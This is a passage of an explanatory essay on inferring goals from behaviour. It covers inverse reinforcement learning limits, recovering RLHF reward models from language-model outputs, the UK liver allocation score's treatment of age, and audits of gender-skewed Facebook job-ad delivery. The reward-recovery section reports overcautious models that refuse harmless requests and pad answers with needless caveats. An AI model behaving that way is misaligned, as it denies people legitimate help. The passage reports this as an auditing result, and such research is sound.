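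2. The pair with zero reward and a fixed rule takes only a few instructions more than the policy. So does a pair that simply rewards whatever the policy does, like the broken thermostat's utility function. Both are therefore close to the minimum.
3. Anyone can reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner minimise instead of maximise. This takes two small edits, so a reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
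4. The pair that people would recognise as correct is probably more complex than these, because it must specify every bias.

The paper illustrates the last step with an experiment in which recalling the final digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A correct account would have to specify the size of this effect for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, but the observer can't determine from the policy alone which part of a price is bias and which is taste.

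The first three steps are proofs, given a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. They fail without that condition, because one could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann present the fourth step as a conjecture and support it with evidence that people's judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one person. The conjecture clearly holds for the example car, because the last row of the table needs an extra clause about overlooked objects, so a preference for short descriptions picks a false row. Every row predicts the same observations, so simplicity lacks the advantage it has in science, where simple theories tend to predict new observations well.

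People nevertheless often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share beliefs, which observation alone can't supply, about which rewards are plausible and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. One such assumption, that no carmaker wants its cars to hit people, rules out the second row of the table. It doesn't help us choose between a ratio of 1 and a ratio of 99, because a carmaker could plausibly have built either.

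### What knowledge of the structure adds

An engineer who can inspect the car's internals has more evidence, and there are different levels of access. With black-box access, an observer can try any input and record the output. With white-box access, the observer can also run the code step by step, but the variables and modules have meaningless names. With structured access, the observer knows what each part is for, such as which part holds beliefs and which holds preferences. Complete access at one level doesn't determine the next, because many programs produce the same outputs and people can label the parts of one program in many ways.

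White-box access to the example car would reveal a cut-off of 0.5 in one place and 0.01 in another. It wouldn't settle whether the 0.5 is part of the car's beliefs ("nobody is there") or its preferences ("don't stop for faint objects"), because the code runs the same way under either label. A richer concept of preference can help. For example, we expect preferences to change more slowly than beliefs as new information arrives. But this test doesn't show which kind either cut-off is, because both are constants.

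A better clue is how the rest of the system uses a module's output. For example, a robot's subroutine for gripping an object might always turn on a radio first. An observer can't tell from the subroutine alone whether this is a poor plan. It is if higher-level code counts the steps to keep them low, but if having the radio on is also a goal of the higher-level code, the subroutine is doing its job well.

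The example car's planner uses the detector's list to estimate the risk of a collision, and it treats a gap in the list as empty road. A cut-off of 0.5 makes the detector bad at supporting that estimate, and the attribution of a ratio of 99 to the planner stands. But suppose the team chose 0.5 to pass a company release test that limits needless stops. Then the cut-off serves a company goal and isn't a mistake, so the same two numbers support a different attribution.

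The car's structure also determines what IRL can recover from its driving record. Fitting the whole car gives the ratio of 1 calculated earlier. If the analyst fits only the planner, the data contain only objects with a probability of at least 0.5, and the planner brakes for all of them. The analyst can infer that the planner's threshold must be 0.5 or lower, and its ratio therefore at least 1, but cannot determine from the record that the ratio is 99.

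Fitting software would still produce an estimate of the ratio. In the maximum-entropy model, raising the penalty for hitting a person makes braking more probable for every object in the record, so the fit keeps improving as the ratio rises towards infinity. Only a limit or a prior chosen by the analyst keeps the estimate finite, so it might be 20 or 2,000 for reasons unrelated to the car. A careful analyst would report the lower bound instead.

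Engineers who can intervene can do better. They can find the planner's threshold of 0.01 by inserting objects, as described earlier, and they can also lower the detector's cut-off to 0.2 and watch the whole car. If the car treated the two errors as equally bad, a more sensitive detector wouldn't change when it brakes, but the actual car would start braking at 0.2. Armstrong and Mindermann's results don't rule this out, because their observer knows the agent's full policy but can't replace its parts.

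### Estimating one weight for each module

If the analyst already knows the modules, IRL can estimate how much each contributes. In *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, Rothkopf and Ballard (2013) simulated a person walking along a pavement with three tasks: staying on the path, avoiding obstacles and reaching targets. Each task has its own module with its own states and reward. As in Q-decomposition, the walker adds up the modules' estimates of future reward (Q) and favours actions with a high sum.

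If a module's reward doubles, its Q-values double too. The analyst can therefore work out each module's values once, for a reward of 1, and write the value of an action a as

Q(a) = w₁Q₁(a) + w₂Q₂(a) + w₃Q₃(a).

Only the three weights remain unknown, and Rothkopf and Ballard make them add up to one. Each module has 121 states, so the analyst deals with 363 in total, while a single description of the whole task would need more than 1.7 million.

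In simulation, the method recovered the true weights with a typical error below 0.15 for nearly every combination, and the recovered weights predicted how the walker would behave among new arrangements of objects. The method became unreliable when the pavement held fewer than about 20 objects, because the walker had too few encounters that could reveal a tradeoff.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, tried a refined version on 25 people walking through a virtual room. They corrected a questionable step in the original mathematics, which multiplied the modules' choice probabilities as if the modules had chosen independently and happened to agree. They also let each module discount distant rewards at its own rate. The participants had to follow a path and, depending on the instructions, also avoid obstacles, collect targets or do both.

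The team could therefore test whether the weights were stable. They took the obstacle weight from the trials with obstacles, the target weight from the trials with targets, and the average path weight from both, then compared these with the weights they estimated when people did all three tasks at once. The combined weights for targets, obstacles and path were 0.18, 0.42 and 0.41, and the weights estimated from the three-task trials were 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40. These are group averages, so they could hide changes in individuals, but they show weights from some situations predicting weights in another, which is the kind of evidence needed to attribute values. The weights of tasks that the instructions left out were not stable.

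In the condition with all three tasks, the model's predicted direction differed from the person's actual direction by 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 degrees for an IRL method without modules. A version of the model that gave every instructed task a weight of 1 was off by 30 degrees. The estimated weights therefore added little to the accuracy, most of which came from specifying which tasks mattered and how each worked.

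Modular IRL assumes that the analyst knows the modules and what each responds to, that the modules' rewards and state changes are independent, and that their values add up. Rothkopf and Ballard defend these assumptions for walking, since moving relative to an obstacle is generally independent of moving relative to a target. They also cite an experiment in which people chose with both hands at once, and a model with separate values for each hand described the choices better. Cost terms inside a car's planner may also satisfy these assumptions. A detector and a planner don't, because the detector's output is the planner's state. If the detector deletes a pedestrian, it changes what the planner values instead of adding a competing value to the sum. The safety check that deleted "pass" in the delivery van example doesn't fit either, because no finite weight in a sum is equivalent to a veto.

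### Recovering the reward used to train a language model

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score highly. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting point. The reward model may contain flaws, such as a preference for long answers, and outsiders can rarely inspect it. Two recent studies tried to reconstruct the reward from text, using training runs in which the true reward was known.

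Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, trained small open models to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave the same prompts to each model before and after training and collected completions of about 20 tokens. Their method represents each text as a list of numbers, φ, taken from the language model's own internal representation. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, θ·φ, and that the trained model's completion beats the original model's with probability

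1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ_trained − φ_original))),

where α is a fixed scale. Many settings of θ fit the data, so the method keeps a probability distribution over them instead of a single best answer. It updates this distribution in five rounds as it sees more text. The team repeated the test with a reward for helpfulness.

| Objective | Model | Pairs in which the recovered reward favours the trained model's text | Chance of ranking a good text above a bad one |
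|---|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity | Llama 3.2 1B | 75% | 0.83 |
| Low toxicity | Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness | Llama 3.2 1B | 73% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0.70 |

Guessing would score 50% and 0.5. Nobody judged which completion in a pair was better, so the third column measures how well the method can tell which model wrote a text. A perfect score may be impossible because both completions were harmless in many pairs. Even on high-risk prompts, the original models produced toxic text only about 12% to 26% of the time. The last column better tests whether the method found the known objective, and it shows good recovery for toxicity and moderate recovery for helpfulness.

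Bou and colleagues also retrained the original model on the recovered reward. Rewards from the second round or later reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward had. With the first-round reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Yet in a separate comparison, a reward fitted in a single round identified the trained model's text slightly more often than one fitted in five rounds (76.0% versus 75.2%). Two rewards can therefore fit the recorded text about equally well but produce very different behavior when a model is trained on them.

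The distribution narrowed over five rounds, which the team takes as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. The ambiguity did shrink within the family of rewards they allowed, but the narrowing is weak evidence that the family is right. In a model of this form, each new pair generally adds information about θ, so the distribution would narrow even if the true reward weren't a weighted sum of these numbers. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is restrictive. Training a new model on the reward provides much stronger evidence, because that test could have failed, and it did fail in the first round.

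### Reward as a change in probability

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a more flexible reward and started from the mathematics of RLHF. Let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving response y to a prompt, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting. If training finds the best possible compromise between the reward R and the penalty, the trained model's probability is

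π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives

R(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. Suppose training raises the probability of a polite refusal from 2% to 8% and lowers that of a blunt one from 8% to 2%. The logarithms of the probability ratios are 1.39 and −1.39, so the polite refusal's reward must be 2.8β higher. This reward measures what training changed. If the original model already avoided insults and training left that habit alone, the reward for avoiding insults would be zero, however reliably the trained model avoids them. The trained model's overall priorities depend on the original model as well as on this reward.

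To avoid computing Z, Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick the trained model's response out of a set with four responses from the original model. The network's score for a response is the recovered reward. They tested this on Llama 2 7B with five publicly known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and both ranked pairs of responses in the same order in 84% to 88% of cases.

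Models trained on the recovered reward behaved much like those trained on the true reward. When GPT-4 compared their responses, the recovered-reward models won 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. A standard method that imitates the trained model's preferences without building a separate reward did slightly better, at 49.6% against 48.1%. Reproducing the behaviour therefore doesn't require finding a reward, but a separate reward has the advantage that people can inspect it.

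Beigi and colleagues therefore split the recovered reward into a sum of simpler features and looked for those that contributed unusually much to known bad responses. In models that had learned to write at length for its own sake, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. In overcautious models they found 19, including refusal templates and hedging. Penalising these features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the features influenced behaviour. But the team needed a labelled set of bad responses, typically 100 to 500, to find the features, so the method is less suited to discovering unsuspected flaws.

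Both studies avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem as the Volkswagen team did, by knowing the planner. Here the planner is a training procedure that starts from a known model and pushes it towards higher reward, which rules out the reward with its sign reversed. Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards could still produce the same model and say they need only one that faithfully explains the shift in behaviour, which is an as-if reading. The models in both studies were small by current standards, and each had a single known objective. A commercial model goes through several stages of training with different objectives, and outsiders often can't sample from its earlier versions.

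### When filters and tools surround the model

Both studies examined bare models, without the filters and tools of a finished product. Suppose a company takes a model that gives a toxic answer to some prompts 20% of the time, does no further training, and adds a filter that blocks toxic answers and makes the model try again. An analyst comparing the product's answers with the original model's would find that the probability of a toxic answer had fallen from 20% to zero. By the formula for R, the reward for toxicity would be minus infinity. In practice the software would return a large penalty whose size depended on its settings, as it did for the planner that never saw a faint object.

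This is a reasonable description of the product, which behaves as if toxic answers were unacceptable, but it is false of the model, because no training ever penalised them. The difference matters once a developer uses the same model in another product without the filter. A second company might train its model until only 2% of its answers to those prompts are toxic, then add the same filter. Both products would have a toxicity rate of zero, and only testing the models without the filter would show which product depends on it.

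Bou and colleagues treat each prompt as a single decision with no later consequences, which suits a 20-token completion but not a model that uses tools. A model that searches the web or runs code chooses a series of actions, and each result changes what it can do next. An analyst would need a transition model for the tools and a record of what they returned. For example, if a shopping assistant's search tool listed products from only three shops, all its recommendations would come from those shops. An analyst who had only the users' questions and the final answers would infer that the assistant strongly preferred them. With the search results, the analyst could see that the assistant had no products from other shops to recommend, so its recommendations were not evidence of a preference.

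## The UK liver allocation score and the age of patients

NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that allocates donated organs in the UK, publishes the formula that ranks most adults waiting for a liver, so nobody has to infer a reward from its choices. An analyst can audit the formula's behaviour by changing patients' details and seeing how their priority changes, which auditors of most commercial systems can't do.

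Until March 2018, the agency offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the national scheme that replaced this system for livers from donors after brain death. According to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, patients who won't live long without a transplant come first, followed by small groups such as patients who also need an intestine. Most of the remaining livers go to the adult with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. For livers from donors after circulatory death, the centres still choose the patient.

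Surgeons can decline an offer, so the score is only one part of a composite system. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the scheme's first seven and a half years. In that time, 4,419 livers reached the list that the score ranks, and surgeons transplanted 2,389 of them into the patient named in the offer.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

The score is M2 − M1. M1 is the patient's predicted survival over the next five years without a transplant, and M2 is the predicted survival over five years with this particular liver. A separate statistical model produces each prediction.

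Both models multiply a baseline risk of death by a factor for each of the patient's characteristics. A factor of 2 doubles the risk at every moment, and a factor of 0.5 halves it. The resulting risk determines the chance that the patient will be alive on each future day. Adding up those chances over five years gives the expected survival in days, which can't exceed 1,826.

Statisticians built M1 to predict deaths on the waiting list and M2 to predict deaths and failed transplants after surgery. Neither model ranks age groups, but both use age as an input. NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, reports how the original M1 treats age for patients without cancer. The model multiplies the risk by 0.85 for each year of age and by a second factor, printed as 1.00, for each unit of age squared. If the unrounded second factor were 1.001, the risk would fall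 until about age 81. At 1.002 it would fall until about 41 and then rise, and at 1.004 it would rise from about 20. All three values round to 1.00, so a reader can't tell from the paper's table whether a patient of 60 is in more danger than a patient of 30.

An audit therefore requires the exact factors or a working calculator. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, put a calculator online with his team. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, used it to find out how much her age counted against her, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues recount in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

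### Equally ill, with half the score

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger audit. The team started with 2,093 patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023, of whom 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list. The team combined the patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data, then calculated the predictions and scores.

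| Median | Age 25–49 | Age 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Second prediction minus the first | 712 | 1,336 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD, the UK's standard measure of the severity of liver disease, comes from blood tests, and patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the transplant list. The older and younger patients were equally ill by this measure and by two measures used abroad. Yet three quarters of the older patients had allocation scores above 1,116, while three quarters of the younger ones had scores below 1,095. Some older patients could expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60.

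Subtracting the medians nearly reproduces the median scores. The match isn't exact because the median of a set of differences doesn't always equal the difference between two medians. By this subtraction, M1 accounts for 598 days of the 624-day gap between the age groups, and M2 accounts for the other 26.

Age may not account for all 598 days, because the groups can also differ in their diseases. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), which damages the bile ducts, often appears in people's twenties or thirties. By the factors in the original M1, a PSC patient with a typical level of bilirubin (a waste product that builds up when the liver fails) has about half the risk of an otherwise identical patient with alcohol-related disease. That estimate is very uncertain, but it means some of younger patients' disadvantage could come from their diagnosis. Changing only a patient's age in the calculator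 would separate the effect of age from that of diagnosis.

### What the five-year limit leaves out

M2 barely affects the ranking. Among the older patients in the audit, the middle half of the M2 predictions span 65 days, compared with 329 for M1. For the younger patients, the figures are 89 and 716. One reason is that predictions are capped at five years, and most patients survive that long after a transplant, so most predictions are close to the maximum. M2 is also a weak predictor. Given two patients without cancer, the original model correctly identifies the one who will do better about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

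A younger patient who might live another 40 years with a new liver therefore gets about the same M2 as an older patient who might live another 12. The younger patient's longer predicted survival without a transplant then lowers the score. Narayanan and colleagues report that a patient group warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers had chosen five years because data for longer periods weren't readily available.

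The weights in a formula don't necessarily show which part of it drives the ranking. *Efficiency in Lung Transplant Allocation Strategies* (2018) describes a US lung score that counts only one year:

100 × (PT − 2 × WL + 730) / 1095.

PT is the expected number of days alive in the first year after a transplant, and WL is the expected number in the coming year without one. The designers gave need twice the weight of survival after surgery. The UK formula weights the two equally, but need still dominates because M2, the term for survival after a transplant, hardly varies.

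M1 is also uncertain because most patients on the waiting list receive a transplant, die or leave the list within two years, so there is little data on survival in years three to five. This matters most for younger patients, whose median predicted survival of 861 days exceeds two years. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models, it replaced the baseline survival curve with a simulated one informed by other registries.

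Transplants also distort the data. Before 2018, livers generally went to the patients in most need, so many of the sickest received a transplant before anyone could observe how long they would have lived without one. Treating their departures from the list as ordinary gaps in the data would make waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians therefore gave extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list. This correction works only if the recorded characteristics explain who received a transplant.

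A hypothetical example, starting with the audit's medians, shows what a longer limit could do. It assumes that 85% of transplant patients in both age groups are alive after five years. After that, the older group dies at an invented rate of 6% a year and the younger group at 2%. It also assumes that, without a transplant, almost no older patients live beyond five years, and younger patients continue to die at the constant rate that would give an average survival of 861 days over five years.

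| Years counted | Years gained, age 25–49 | Years gained, age 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| 30 | 18.2 | 14.7 |

On these assumptions, doubling the limit to ten years would leave the gap about the same, and the younger group would overtake the older one only with a limit of between 18 and 19 years. If the older group died at 10% a year instead of 6%, this would happen at just under 15 years. A modest extension might therefore do little for younger patients, and a long one would require predictions far beyond the data behind M2.

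### Giving a simulated patient cancer

In an earlier audit, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) calculated scores for simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added only cancer and recalculated them. A small tumour roughly doubled predicted survival without a transplant, and a large one raised it by about half. Cancer therefore made an offer less likely. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

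The scheme uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, so adding a tumour switches the patient to a model fitted to different people. Patients with cancer often join the list because of the tumour, while their liver still works fairly well. Among patients who received transplants, 24% of those with cancer had ascites (fluid in the abdomen), compared with 58% of the others. M1 doesn't include ascites, so if two patients have the same blood results, the one without cancer is more likely to have a serious complication that M1 misses. Cancer could be a real predictor of longer survival among people on the list, even though a tumour doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

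Seemingly technical settings also affected how patients ranked. M1 includes a factor for the year a patient joined the list, and the statisticians had to choose which past year's factor to apply to new patients. In the original cancer model, using 2011 instead of 2012 would have multiplied every new patient's estimated risk by 3.6. That would have moved cancer patients well up the ranking, although nothing about them had changed.

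Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, defended the score. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Prasad's group argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed to the fall in deaths on the waiting list. Prasad called transplantation "a zero-sum game" in which any adjustment helps one patient by harming another. Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, replied for the critics.

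Stable livers could explain why cancer patients lived longer as a group. That explanation is less convincing for a patient already on the list who then develops a tumour, because the tumour does not stabilise the liver. Recurrence is a reason to predict shorter survival after a transplant, so it belongs in M2, but the implausible result came from M1.

The agency had already updated both models in October 2022, after its monitoring committee raised concerns about how few offers cancer patients received. In the new version, being in hospital multiplied the estimated risk of dying without a transplant by 0.55 for patients without cancer. It also raised their estimated risk after surgery by 20%, so both models lowered the scores of hospital patients. One possible cause is that the sickest hospital patients had received transplants quickly and so dropped out of the waiting-list data. In May 2023,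 the agency set the hospital factor to zero.

### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

Despite these faults, Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly after the scheme began and patients survived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after transplants did not get worse. According to Attia and colleagues, the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients and equalised mortality across ages. This implies that older patients had previously died at a higher rate and so benefited when younger patients lost priority.

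The later record is more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, NHS Blood and Transplant has recorded between 6% and 12%. The early improvement also can't all be attributed to the score, because national sharing of livers replaced regional sharing at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing helped by giving very ill patients in poorly served regions access to more livers.

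### A priority for older people or for people close to death

The audit can be read as showing that the system gives priority to older people, or that it gives priority to people who will probably die soon without a transplant, many of whom happen to be older. The formula supports the second reading in one respect, because it contains no bonus for age outside the two predictions. Two patients with the same M1 and M2 get the same score whether they are 30 or 65. With equal M2, a 30-year-old who would probably live 100 days without a transplant ranks above a 65-year-old who would probably live 600 days.

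But M1 uses age to predict who is close to death, and it could overestimate the danger to older patients. Entering a different age for a patient in the calculator shows how much the prediction changes, but not whether the new prediction is right.

A better test would compare younger and older patients for whom M1 predicts the same survival without a transplant, say 400 days. If those who receive no transplant live equally long in both age groups, the score reflects the risk of near-term death. If the older patients live longer, M1 is giving them extra priority that their risk doesn't justify.

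The test is hard to run in the UK because the patients with the highest scores tend to receive transplants, which again hides how long they would have lived without them. Records from the US or from Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, might help because neither system prioritises liver patients by age. Many patients in those records would also have received transplants, but not because a formula favoured older patients.

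For now, the reading based on near-term deaths fits better. It explains why the scheme reduced deaths on the waiting list, and it predicts which patient will rank first when age favours one and danger favours the other. This is provisional because Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data may have made the scheme's predictions inaccurate. Under either reading, the system doesn't maximise the years of life that transplants add, because it ignores every year after the fifth.

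### The 2025 review

The agency reviewed the scheme in 2025. In a joint submission, PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities asked the agency to consider giving more weight to years of life beyond the five-year limit.

According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, the draft recommendations instead proposed a score based on need, which could include quality of life as well as the risk of death. The draft recommended that the score should not use age "as an unadjusted variable". Patients would be able to appeal against their priority, and those with certain diagnoses would receive extra points. The draft also called for a tool that patients and others could use to calculate scores.

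Replacing predicted benefit with need might change the ranking less than it seems, because M2 already has so little influence. The recommendation on age could matter much more. If older patients do die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, as M1 predicts, a score that ignored age would help younger patients but probably lead to more deaths on the waiting list. If M1 overestimates the difference, correcting this would help younger patients with few additional deaths. Comparing M1's predictions with actual survival at each age would therefore help the agency decide how to adjust for age.

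Derek Manas, the agency's medical director for organ donation and transplantation, announced in December 2025 that the committee had finished its review. Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford were to lead the implementation (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). Rowe co-wrote both the cancer audit and the age audit. The timetable matters to patients. PSC Support reported that, after more than five years, the agency had still not made some changes it had agreed to make.

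## Job adverts that reach more men than women

Anyone with the liver calculator can change a patient's age and see how the score changes, but nobody outside Facebook can do this for an advert, because the platform's predictions are secret and who sees an advert also depends on what other companies are bidding. Outside auditors therefore buy adverts, change one thing at a time, and compare the platform's reports on who saw them. Unlike people who study robotaxis through incident records, they don't have to wait for something to go wrong. But the platform's reports contain only totals, as *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) points out, so an auditor can learn what share of the viewers were women but not why a particular woman never saw the advert.

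### How an advert reaches a screen

An employer who advertises on Facebook supplies a picture and some text, chooses an audience, such as all adults in the US, and sets a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Facebook usually does the bidding. Each time it has space to show someone an advert, it runs an auction among the adverts whose audience includes that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

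total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the person is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. The platform also spreads each budget over time and avoids showing a person ads from the same advertiser in quick succession.

Suppose an employer bids 50 cents a click and Facebook expects 2% of people like this viewer to click. Ignoring advert quality, the job advert is worth 1 cent. A shoe shop bids $1 with an expected click rate of 1.5%, so its advert is worth 1.5 cents and wins. The job advert would win if the shop dropped out, if the employer bid more than 75 cents, or if Facebook's estimate for the job advert rose above 3%. The shop wants customers, the employer wants applicants, and Facebook wants people to engage with adverts, but none of them has to care whether the viewer is a man or a woman.

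### A careers advert in 191 countries

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The site ran the same Facebook advert, "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18. It bid at most 20 cents a click, then raised the limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones, where the advert had reached too few people.

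| Age | Times shown to men | Times shown to women | Clicks by men | Clicks by women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 1,156 | 1,171 |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 873 | 758 |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 501 | 480 |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 413 | 414 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 320 | 363 |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 307 | 321 |

In total, Facebook showed the advert to men 28% more often than to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, the gap was 45%. These figures understate the difference in the number of people reached, because women who saw the advert tended to see it more times than men who saw it.

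Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it, which counts against the explanation that Facebook had learned that women ignore such adverts. Nor was there a shortage of women to show it to, since they made up 54% of Facebook's US users and were more active than men. Lambrecht and Tucker also used World Bank data on women's education, employment and legal equality to test whether the platform had learned local prejudice. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached was not reliably larger or smaller in countries that scored well.

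The remaining explanation was price. Facebook used to suggest bids to advertisers for each group of users. These averaged 45 cents overall and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, with the difference concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. At one online retailer, women who clicked on adverts were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart, which may explain the higher bids. Shops may therefore outbid a careers site to reach women.

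The careers site paid almost the same per click for men and women, about 12 cents. This does not rule out the explanation, because the site had set the same maximum bid for everyone. If reaching a woman cost more than that, the site lost the auction and paid nothing, so the average leaves out the women who were most expensive to reach.

Results from other platforms were mixed. On Google's display network, men also saw the advert more often, although women were more likely to click. The reported click rates and prices imply that a thousand showings there cost nearly twice as much for women. On Instagram, women received only about one in seven showings, but they were also less likely to click, so predicted clicks alone may explain the gap. On Twitter, men again saw the advert more often, yet a thousand showings cost about 71 cents for men and 59 cents for women. If price were the reason, showings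 to women should have cost more, though these figures leave out the auctions the advert lost. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence about rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right.

### How saving money can produce the skew

A small example shows how price alone could make a job advert reach more men than women. Suppose Facebook auctions 1,000 chances to show an advert to a man and 1,000 to show one to a woman. Everyone is equally likely to click on the job advert, and the winner of each auction pays just enough to beat the best rival. That price is 1 cent for 600 of the men and 3 cents for the other 400. Shops want to reach women, so only 300 of the women cost 1 cent and the other 700 cost 3 cents.

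The bidding software has no information about anyone's sex. It buys the cheapest showings first, and when those run out, it buys the more expensive ones at random.

| Employer's budget | Shown to men | Shown to women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.00 | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| $25.50 | 800 | 650 | 55% |
| $42.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

With $9, the employer reaches twice as many men as women, even though it asked for both, the software ignores sex, and the shops don't know about the job. The computer scientists Dwork and Ilvento had already shown in theory that parts that are each fair on their own can be unfair when combined.

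Publishing the bidding code would not have exposed the skew towards men. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that a regulator who read the code would have found software that tries to keep advertisers' costs down. The skew depends on the shops' bids, which aren't in the code.

The employer's report would look the same if the shops bid equally for men and women but Facebook underestimated women's interest in the job. The advert would then need a higher bid to win an auction for a woman, so women would still cost more to reach. An auditor would have to vary more than the budget to find out which of these happened.

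### Changing one thing at a time

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to separate these causes. To get comparable audiences, they generated lists of a million random North American phone numbers and uploaded them to Facebook, which matched about 220,000 users per list. They repeated important tests on all US adults.

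They first tested the effect of budget by running one advert with daily limits of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, keeping its content and target audience the same. The people who saw it were more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones. The invented auction shows the same pattern, except that the real share of men fell below half, which could happen because more of Facebook's US users are women. The test shows that the budget alone can change who sees an advert. It doesn't show why women were more expensive to reach, because Facebook told its advertisers that a low relevance score also raises the price of delivery.

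Next the team fixed the budget and varied the content. An advert about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached one that was more than 90% female. To find out which part of the adverts caused the skew, the team stripped both down to a web link and a blank picture, then added the parts back. The audiences for the bare adverts were 48% and 40% male, respectively. Adding text and headlines made little difference, but adding the pictures brought back the full skew.

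Two results suggest that the skew did not come only from Facebook noticing who clicked and finding more people like them. The skew was there from the start of each run, before many people could have clicked. And when the team swapped the pictures of two running adverts after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

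One test ruled out viewers' reactions to the pictures as the cause of the difference in delivery. The team made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the file still contained the image. Among all US users, adverts with stereotypically masculine pictures went to an audience that was 58% male, and those with feminine pictures to one that was 44% male. Delivery was statistically indistinguishable whether the pictures were visible or not. People can't respond differently to identical white squares, so software at Facebook was almost certainly classifying the pictures and predicting who would like them. Those predictions may still come from how users responded to earlier adverts.

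To control for rival bids, the team advertised 11 kinds of job at the same time, to the same audience and with the same budget, so all the adverts faced the same outside competition. If content made no difference, all 11 should have reached similar audiences, though not necessarily balanced ones. Instead, the audience for lumber jobs was 90% male, and the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female. Facebook doesn't report race, so the team built an audience from North Carolina voter records in which Black and white users lived in different areas, and inferred race from location. They estimated that the audience for lumber jobs was 72% white and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black.

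Ali and colleagues note that they tested their own adverts, so other lumber adverts might reach different people. They call the differences "skew" and don't claim that all skew is wrong, but they warn that it may be illegal in adverts for jobs and housing.

### A settlement, new audits and two rulings

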